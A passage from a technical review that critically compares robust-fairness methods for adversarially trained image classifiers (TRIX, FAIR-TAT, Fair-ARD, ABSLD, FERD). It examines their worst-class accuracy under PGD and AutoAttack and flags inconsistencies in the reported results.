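TRIX, which Medi and colleagues published in July 2025, combines DAFA's weights with targeted and untargeted attacks. If a class's weight is at or below the average, TRIX pushes its images toward random wrong classes. Classes with higher weights get the usual untargeted attack. After 70 epochs, TRIX also uses the weights to scale the loss and the training limits, as DAFA does.

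TRIX's stated aim is to give weak classes the stronger attack, but a class with a low weight is not always strong. In the three-class example above, TRIX would use the untargeted attack only on cat. Dog would get the targeted attack because DAFA had moved so much of dog's weight to cat.

Medi and colleagues report these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, apparently under A3 (in percent, five seeds):

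| Method | ResNet-18, average | ResNet-18, worst class | PreActResNet-18, average | PreActResNet-18, worst class | WRN-28-10, average | WRN-28-10, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.7 | 23.1 | 49.9 | 23.4 | 50.1 | 24.1 |
| FAIR-TAT | 50.3 | 28.1 | 48.7 | 27.7 | 50.4 | 29.3 |
| DAFA | 49.5 | 30.2 | 49.5 | 30.3 | 51.9 | 33.2 |
| TRIX | 49.1 | 32.7 | 49.2 | 31.0 | 52.1 | 34.6 |

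TRIX gains 7.6 to 10.5 points over TRADES in the worst class, but only 0.7 to 2.5 over DAFA. Its results on the large network are close to the 34.2% in the worst class and 53.0% on average that Lee and colleagues measured for DAFA on WRN28. Most of TRIX's gain over TRADES therefore seems to come from the part it shares with DAFA.

An ablation under PGD supports the same conclusion. Mixing the two kinds of attack, without DAFA's weights or margins, raised worst-class accuracy from 26.8% to 28.2%. DAFA alone reached 36.5%, and TRIX reached 38.9%. With margins but equal loss weights, the mixed attack did half a point worse than the untargeted one.

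Some details of the TRIX paper make small differences hard to interpret. It gives the training length as 110 epochs in one place and 150 in another. It describes an average over the last five epochs, but also refers to the highest worst-class result among the final checkpoints. It also lowers a method's ρ score when average robustness rises. CFA, which raised both average and worst-class robustness on ResNet-18, therefore gets 0.14 instead of the 0.19 it would get under Li and Liu's definition.

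The STL-10 results on the two smaller networks are also too similar to each other. For all seven methods tested, worst-class robustness on PreActResNet-18 is between 0.913 and 0.919 times the figure for ResNet-18, although the spread across runs is as large as 1.4 points. Separately trained models are very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio. Until someone explains it, the second set of STL-10 results should not count as independent evidence. The CIFAR-10 results do not show this pattern.

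FAIR-TAT does much better here than in its own paper. Its worst-class accuracy with TRADES is 28.1%, compared with 20.8% in its own paper, and its gain over TRADES is 5.0 points, compared with 2.1. The same researchers wrote both papers, so the discrepancy is more likely to come from differences in training or checkpoints than from a misunderstanding of the method.

Medi and colleagues also tested TRIX on Tiny-ImageNet with three seeds. On ResNet-18, robust accuracy on the weakest fifth of the classes was 1.2% for TRADES, 2.2% for DAFA and 3.0% for TRIX. TRIX also had the highest average, at 12.9% against 11.1% for TRADES. On PreActResNet-18, the three methods differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the weakest classes.

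### Targeted training and AutoAttack

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are targeted, so a model trained on targeted attacks might have an advantage. A perfect attack would give it none. With $z_i$ for the logits, the order of the two searches makes no difference:

$$\max_\delta\max_{j\neq y}(z_j-z_y) = \max_{j\neq y}\max_\delta(z_j-z_y)$$

An image that withstands every possible targeted attack toward every wrong class is robust. Targeted training could therefore distort the result only by making the attacks actually run miss adversarial perturbations that exist. AutoAttack limits this risk because an image must also withstand two untargeted attacks, APGD-CE and Square Attack.

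When the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy fell by 4.2 points for PGD-AT but only 1.0 point for PGD-AT with FAIR-TAT. The PGD test may overstate PGD-AT's robustness because PGD-AT trains on the same kind of untargeted attack. FAIR-TAT's larger gain under AutoAttack could therefore be real.

Its gains under Square Attack suggest that the benefit extends beyond targeted attacks, but some of the baseline results look odd. Against TRADES, Square Attack was weaker than PGD on average (54.0% robust accuracy compared with 52.9%) but stronger in the worst class (22.4% compared with 25.9%). This is possible but needs a rerun to confirm it. Publishing each class's accuracy under all four parts of AutoAttack would show where the gain comes from.

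TRIX shows no sign of such an advantage. It trains its weakest classes on untargeted attacks, and its worst-class accuracy is 6.2 points lower under the stronger attack than under PGD, nearly the same drop as DAFA's. TRIX's gain over TRADES shrinks from 12.1 to 9.5 points, and DAFA's from 9.7 to 7.1.

### Common corruptions

Medi and colleagues also tested whether FAIR-TAT's fairness carries over to CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They conclude that it does, with rare exceptions, but their tables appear to contain copying errors. For seven of the 18 corruptions, from contrast to frost, the worst-class accuracies of PGD-AT and FAIR-TAT are identical to two decimals. On the same seven, PGD-AT with ordinary weight averaging matches FAIR-TAT with CFA exactly.

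On the other eleven corruptions, FAIR-TAT's worst-class accuracy is on average 3.4 points higher than PGD-AT's, compared with 4.5 points higher on clean images. Average accuracy also rises less on corrupted images (from 74.5% to 76.1% over all 18 corruptions) than on clean ones (from 83.5% to 85.5%). The benefit on corrupted images may therefore come simply from FAIR-TAT's higher clean accuracy, which a weaker training attack would also provide.

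## Fair-ARD, ABSLD and FERD: fairness through distillation

Fair-ARD, ABSLD and FERD build on distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one that is already robust. ABSLD has the best evidence of the three. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it raised the worst-class accuracy of a distilled ResNet-18 by 5.5 points. Fair-ARD's gain depends almost entirely on which baseline it is compared with, and FERD's gain on the same network is close in size to random variation.

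### Learning from a robust teacher

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 100%. In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) learns instead from the probabilities that a larger, fixed network (the teacher) gives to every class. These soft labels carry extra information, for example that a particular cat looks somewhat like a dog. A temperature $\tau$, the same divisor of the logits as in GF-Score, controls how sharp they are:

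$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top class, and a high one spreads it out.

Adversarial robustness distillation (ARD) combines distillation with adversarial training. For a clean image $x$, its attacked version $\tilde x$, student $S$ and teacher $T$, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S^\tau(x), y\big) + \alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^\tau(\tilde x),\, T^\tau(x)\big).$$

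The KL term trains the student to give the attacked image the same output that the teacher gives the clean one. RSLAD, a later version, drops the hard label and uses the teacher's soft label for clean images too.

Yue, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness*, measured how much of a teacher's robustness passes to a ResNet-18 student in each class. Under AutoAttack, an ARD student kept 93% of the teacher's robust accuracy on cars but only 73% on cats. An RSLAD student kept 95% and 90%. Robustness was more even across classes in larger students, which suggests that small networks lack the capacity to learn the difficult classes as well as the teacher.

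### Fair-ARD: more weight for vulnerable classes

Fair-ARD multiplies the distillation loss of each class by a weight. It counts the PGD steps needed to break each training image, as GAIRAT does, but then averages the counts over the class. If the average for class $i$ is $\kappa_i$, the weight is

$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{\kappa_i^{\,\beta}},$$

rescaled so that the weights average one. Yue and colleagues use $\beta = 2$. If cats withstand four steps on average and cars eight, the loss on a cat image counts four times as much as the loss on a car image. GAIRAT's weights differ far more.

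Yue and colleagues also added GAIRAT's image-level weights to ARD, which allows a direct comparison between weighting images and weighting classes (accuracies in percent):

| Weights added to ARD | PGD, average | PGD, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 21.6 | 49.1 | 16.9 |
| By image (GAIRAT) | 50.0 | 32.6 | 40.9 | 18.9 |
| By class (Fair-ARD) | 52.1 | 33.2 | 49.1 | 29.2 |

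Under PGD, GAIRAT's weights and Fair-ARD's weights both appear to raise worst-class accuracy by about eleven points. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT keeps only two of those points and lowers average accuracy by eight, while Fair-ARD keeps its whole gain. This supports the earlier argument that moderate class weights avoid GAIRAT's failure.

The 12.3-point gain under AutoAttack is the paper's headline result, but Yue and colleagues chose $\beta$ using this same combination of method, network and dataset, which they acknowledge is why it shows the largest improvement. The abstract also reports a lead of up to 5.3 points over existing fairness methods, which is the lead over ARD with FRL's technique added. A method that penalizes the variance between classes did better than FRL, and Fair-ARD led it by 3.3 points.

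Fair-ARD's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack also depends on the step size of the attack used in training. In Yue and colleagues' tests, that accuracy was 29.2% with a step size of 2/255, 22.8% with 1/255 and 27.0% with 3/255.

### A rerun of Fair-ARD

Zhao and colleagues retrained Fair-ARD and its variants. Besides ARD and RSLAD, the variants build on IAD, which relies on the teacher only where its predictions seem reliable, and MTARD, which uses separate teachers for clean and attacked images. These are worst-class accuracies under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

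| Distillation method | Original, no weights | Original, with weights | Rerun, no weights | Rerun, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 16.9 | 29.2 | – | 25.1 |
| IAD | 18.6 | 25.6 | – | 25.0 |
| RSLAD | 20.9 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| MTARD | 16.1 | 22.6 | – | 22.3 |

Three of the four weighted models came within 0.6 points of their original scores. The fourth, the ARD version, which was used to tune $\beta$, fell by 4.1 points.

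Only RSLAD's gain can be checked against the rerun, where it fell from 4.2 points to −0.1. The weighted model hardly changed, but plain RSLAD scored 4.6 points higher in its worst class than in the original paper. Its average robustness was almost identical in the two studies, at 51.2% and 51.3%. A different choice of checkpoint could explain the higher worst-class score, since Zhao and colleagues' selection rule tends to help an unsteady baseline.

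The weights may still help in some cases. In the rerun, Fair-ARD's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack on MobileNet-v2 was 27.6%, compared with 24.0% in the original paper and 23.9% for the rerun's RSLAD model. Rerunning plain ARD would show how much of the 27.6% comes from the weights.

### ABSLD: sharper labels for hard classes

Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD) changes the labels instead of the weights. In *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) first tested the idea without a teacher. They trained one ResNet-18 with PGD-AT on smoothed labels that gave the correct class 80% and divided the rest equally among the other classes, and another with 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. Accuracy under PGD on the two weakest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average across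 all classes stayed at about 52%.

They also present a theorem that, for two classes, sharper labels for the harder class and smoother ones for the easier class reduce the gap in error between them. But error here means cross-entropy, which can change without any change in accuracy. A model that exactly matched the labels in the experiment would have a cross-entropy of 0.05 on hard classes and 0.43 on easy ones, even though it classified every image correctly. Smoothing an easy class's labels can therefore narrow the gap just by raising that class's loss. The experiment is better evidence, since accuracy on the weak classes rose.

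ABSLD gives each class its own teacher temperature and adjusts it after every epoch:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - \eta\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_j |R_j - \bar R|}$$

$R_k$ is the student's cross-entropy on class $k$, $\bar R$ is the average over classes, and $\eta$ starts at 0.1. All temperatures start at 1, and on CIFAR-10 they stay between 0.5 and 5. ABSLD uses separate sets of temperatures for attacked and clean images. With every temperature fixed at 1, its loss equals RSLAD's, so RSLAD is the natural baseline.

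Suppose the student's losses on attacked images are 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.4 for truck. The average is 1.3, and truck is furthest from it, at a distance of 0.9. One update gives:

| Class | Loss minus average | Change in temperature | New temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.7 | −0.1 × 0.7/0.9 | 0.92 |
| Dog | +0.2 | −0.1 × 0.2/0.9 | 0.98 |
| Truck | −0.9 | +0.1 × 0.9/0.9 | 1.10 |

If the teacher's logits for a cat image are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.92 raises the soft label for cat from 66.5% to 68.9%. Lowering it to the limit of 0.5 would raise the label to 86.7%.

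Because the formula divides by the largest difference, at least one class's temperature always changes by the full $\eta$, even if the classes are nearly equal. The temperatures can therefore drift to their limits, so the choice of limits is important. Zhao and colleagues narrow them to 0.8 and 3 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and to 0.9 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The temperature also sets the logit margins the student learns to reproduce. Dividing the teacher's logits by 0.5 doubles the target margin for a hard class, and dividing them by 5 cuts the target margin for an easy class to a fifth. Very high temperatures could therefore weaken easy classes, as near-zero weights weakened easy images in GAIRAT.

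### ABSLD's gain under each attack

The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are (worst-class accuracies in percent):

| Attack | RSLAD | Fair-ARD | ABSLD | ABSLD's gain over RSLAD | Change in average from RSLAD to ABSLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.7 | 38.5 | 40.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| PGD | 28.5 | 29.9 | 36.5 | +8.0 | +0.5 |
| CW | 27.0 | 28.3 | 32.8 | +5.8 | −0.7 |
| AutoAttack | 25.5 | 25.1 | 31.0 | +5.5 | −1.0 |

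PGD overstates ABSLD's worst-class gain by 2.5 points compared with AutoAttack. ABSLD appears to improve both the worst class and the average under PGD, but under AutoAttack its worst-class gain comes with an average loss of about 1.7 points across the other nine classes, if the same class is worst in both models. On MobileNet-v2, the gain shrinks less, from 7.5 points under PGD to 6.4 under AutoAttack, but the average falls by 2.0 points.

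Most of the gain remains under AutoAttack, and it is several times the usual sampling error, but it was measured on only one checkpoint per method. Zhao and colleagues tried several starting temperatures and values of $\eta$, and the settings they chose had the highest worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack. The other settings scored between 29.8% and 30.9%, so this choice could account for only a small part of the gain.

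In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones throughout training. Worst-class accuracy was 29.8% under CW, 2.8 points above RSLAD's, but 24.4% under AutoAttack, 1.1 points below RSLAD's. Testing only with CW, which was enough to expose GAIRAT, would therefore have wrongly suggested that fixed temperatures improve worst-class robustness over RSLAD. Average robustness under AutoAttack was 45.3%, almost six points below RSLAD's, which fits the concern about small margins in easy classes. The fixed version also has a slightly better NSD than the adaptive one under AutoAttack, although its worst class is 6.6 points less robust.

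ABSLD can also be combined with the older techniques. Adding class weights raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.0% to 31.8%, and also giving hard classes larger perturbation limits raised it to 35.0%. That exceeds the 33.7% that FAAL reached with a similar network trained from scratch. Average robustness was 49.2%, 2.1 points below RSLAD's.

### How the baseline decides the verdict

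Zhao and colleagues' results allow comparisons with four baselines that have no fairness technique. AdaAD is another distillation method, which also uses the teacher's outputs on attacked images. All figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Baseline | Worst class (%) | Fair-ARD's gain | ABSLD's gain | Change in average, Fair-ARD | Change in average, ABSLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
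| PGD-AT | 16.8 | +8.3 | +14.2 | +1.5 | +3.8 |
| TRADES | 25.9 | −0.8 | +5.1 | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| AdaAD | 24.7 | +0.4 | +6.3 | −2.9 | −0.7 |
| RSLAD | 25.5 | −0.4 | +5.5 | −3.3 | −1.0 |

Fair-ARD has an 8.3-point worst-class gain over PGD-AT and a higher average. It has no worst-class gain over TRADES or RSLAD, and its average is much lower than RSLAD's. ABSLD has a worst-class gain over every baseline, but whether it raises or lowers the average depends on whether the baseline had a teacher.

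ABSLD's lead over TRADES combines the effect of its teacher, a WRN-34-10, with that of the fairness technique. RSLAD also has a teacher but no fairness technique, which makes it possible to separate the two:

| Step | Change in average | Change in worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES to RSLAD (adds the teacher) | +3.1 | −0.4 |
| RSLAD to ABSLD (adds class temperatures) | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| TRADES to ABSLD | +2.1 | +5.1 |

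The teacher accounts for the higher average, so that average is not evidence that ABSLD improves fairness without a trade-off. The class temperatures account for the fairer result. This separation is imperfect because the training schedules also differ.

ABSLD's final score still depends on the teacher. Zhao and colleagues tested class temperatures without a teacher, using smoothed labels. The temperatures raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.0% to 25.7%, a larger gain than with the teacher, but lowered average accuracy from 47.2% to 46.1%. That worst-class accuracy is no better than TRADES's and is 3.8 points below that of WAT, which also has no teacher. ABSLD's 1.5-point lead over WAT with a teacher therefore doesn't show that adjusting labels works better than adjusting class weights. Training WAT's class weights with the same teacher would be a fairer test.

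The same question about baselines applies to class weights used without a teacher. When Yue and colleagues added their class weights to TRADES, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 21.2% to 25.9%, but Zhao and colleagues' plain TRADES model also scored 25.9%.

### ABSLD on datasets with more classes

On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, Zhao and colleagues found (accuracies in percent, with the ten weakest classes as the worst 10%):

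| Method | ResNet-18, average | ResNet-18, worst 10% | MobileNet-v2, average | MobileNet-v2, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 26.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 3.3 |
| Fair-ARD (RSLAD version) | 26.2 | 3.9 | 25.8 | 4.0 |
| CFA (no teacher) | 25.8 | 4.9 | 23.8 | 3.2 |
| ABSLD | 25.4 | 5.6 | 24.6 | 6.7 |

ABSLD gains 1.9 points over RSLAD on ResNet-18, which is 19 of the 1,000 images in those classes and about twice the sampling error. Its 3.4-point gain on MobileNet-v2 is clearer. Fair-ARD's gains are within the noise. ABSLD's gains look larger under PGD, at 3.1 and 5.1 points, as they did on CIFAR-10.

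ABSLD compares less favorably with CFA, which doesn't use a teacher. On ResNet-18, CFA comes within 0.7 points of ABSLD on the weakest classes and has a slightly higher average. Even in the best of these results, attacks succeed on more than 93% of the images in the weakest classes.

On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack on the weakest tenth of the classes was 0.9% for RSLAD, 1.2% for Fair-ARD and 2.3% for ABSLD. ABSLD's average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than RSLAD's.

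### FERD: distillation without the training data

Sometimes a developer has a robust teacher but not the images it was trained on. Data-free distillation replaces those images with synthetic ones produced by a network called a generator. In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that students trained this way have larger differences between classes than their teachers, even when the generator produces equal numbers of images per class.

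FERD makes three changes:

- **More images of weak classes.** FERD attacks the synthetic images and measures the teacher's average margin in each class. Classes with lower margins get more images. The weakest class received 31% of them instead of 10%.
- **Balanced synthetic images.** It identifies the internal features that small disturbances affect most, and trains the generator so that these features alone don't favor any class.
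- **More varied attacks.** The training attack moves the teacher's output away from its original prediction, with a penalty for outputs that are far from uniform. This penalty has the same limitation as BAT's uniform terms.

The training attack targets the teacher, not the student, so it may miss weaknesses that only the student has.

In the September 2025 results, a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 had 38.6% worst-class accuracy under PGD, which would put it ahead of ABSLD. Under AutoAttack it had 19.6%, more than eleven points behind ABSLD and 1.1 points ahead of the best earlier data-free method. The revised version that Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR gives very different figures for the weaker attacks (worst-class accuracies in percent):

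| Attack | Best earlier method, 2025 version | FERD, 2025 version | Best earlier method, 2026 version | FERD, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.8 | 46.9 | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| PGD | 37.0 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| CW | 28.9 | 30.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| AutoAttack | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.5 | 20.8 |

FERD's training loss changed between the versions, but the trained models for the earlier methods appear to be the same. Their clean accuracies on this network match to two decimals, and their AutoAttack averages differ by at most 0.05 points. Yet the worst-class accuracy of one earlier method, Fast, fell from 37.0% to 20.1% under PGD. The 2025 tests probably used weaker attacks than intended, perhaps because of an error in the perturbation limit, but the AutoAttack results were reliable from the start.

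Under AutoAttack, FERD beats the best earlier method by 2.3 points, but its accuracy is lower under CW than under AutoAttack, at 19.3%. If each model is judged by its lowest score, FERD leads by only 1.5 points. The choice of settings may account for some of that lead. Li and colleagues tried several weights for the generator's loss terms, and the setting they chose had the highest worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack. Three similar settings scored between 18.9% and 20.3%.

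The evidence is better on MobileNet-v2, where FERD reached 20.3% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 13.7% for the best earlier method. But FERD also raised average accuracy there by 5.5 points, so most of the improvement is in general robustness. On ResNet-18, average accuracy rose by 3.7 points, more than worst-class accuracy did.

FERD's apparent gain on CIFAR-100 disappeared between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, its ResNet-18 student has 4.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on the weakest tenth of the classes, compared with 1.7% for the best earlier method. In the 2026 version, both methods have 1.7%.
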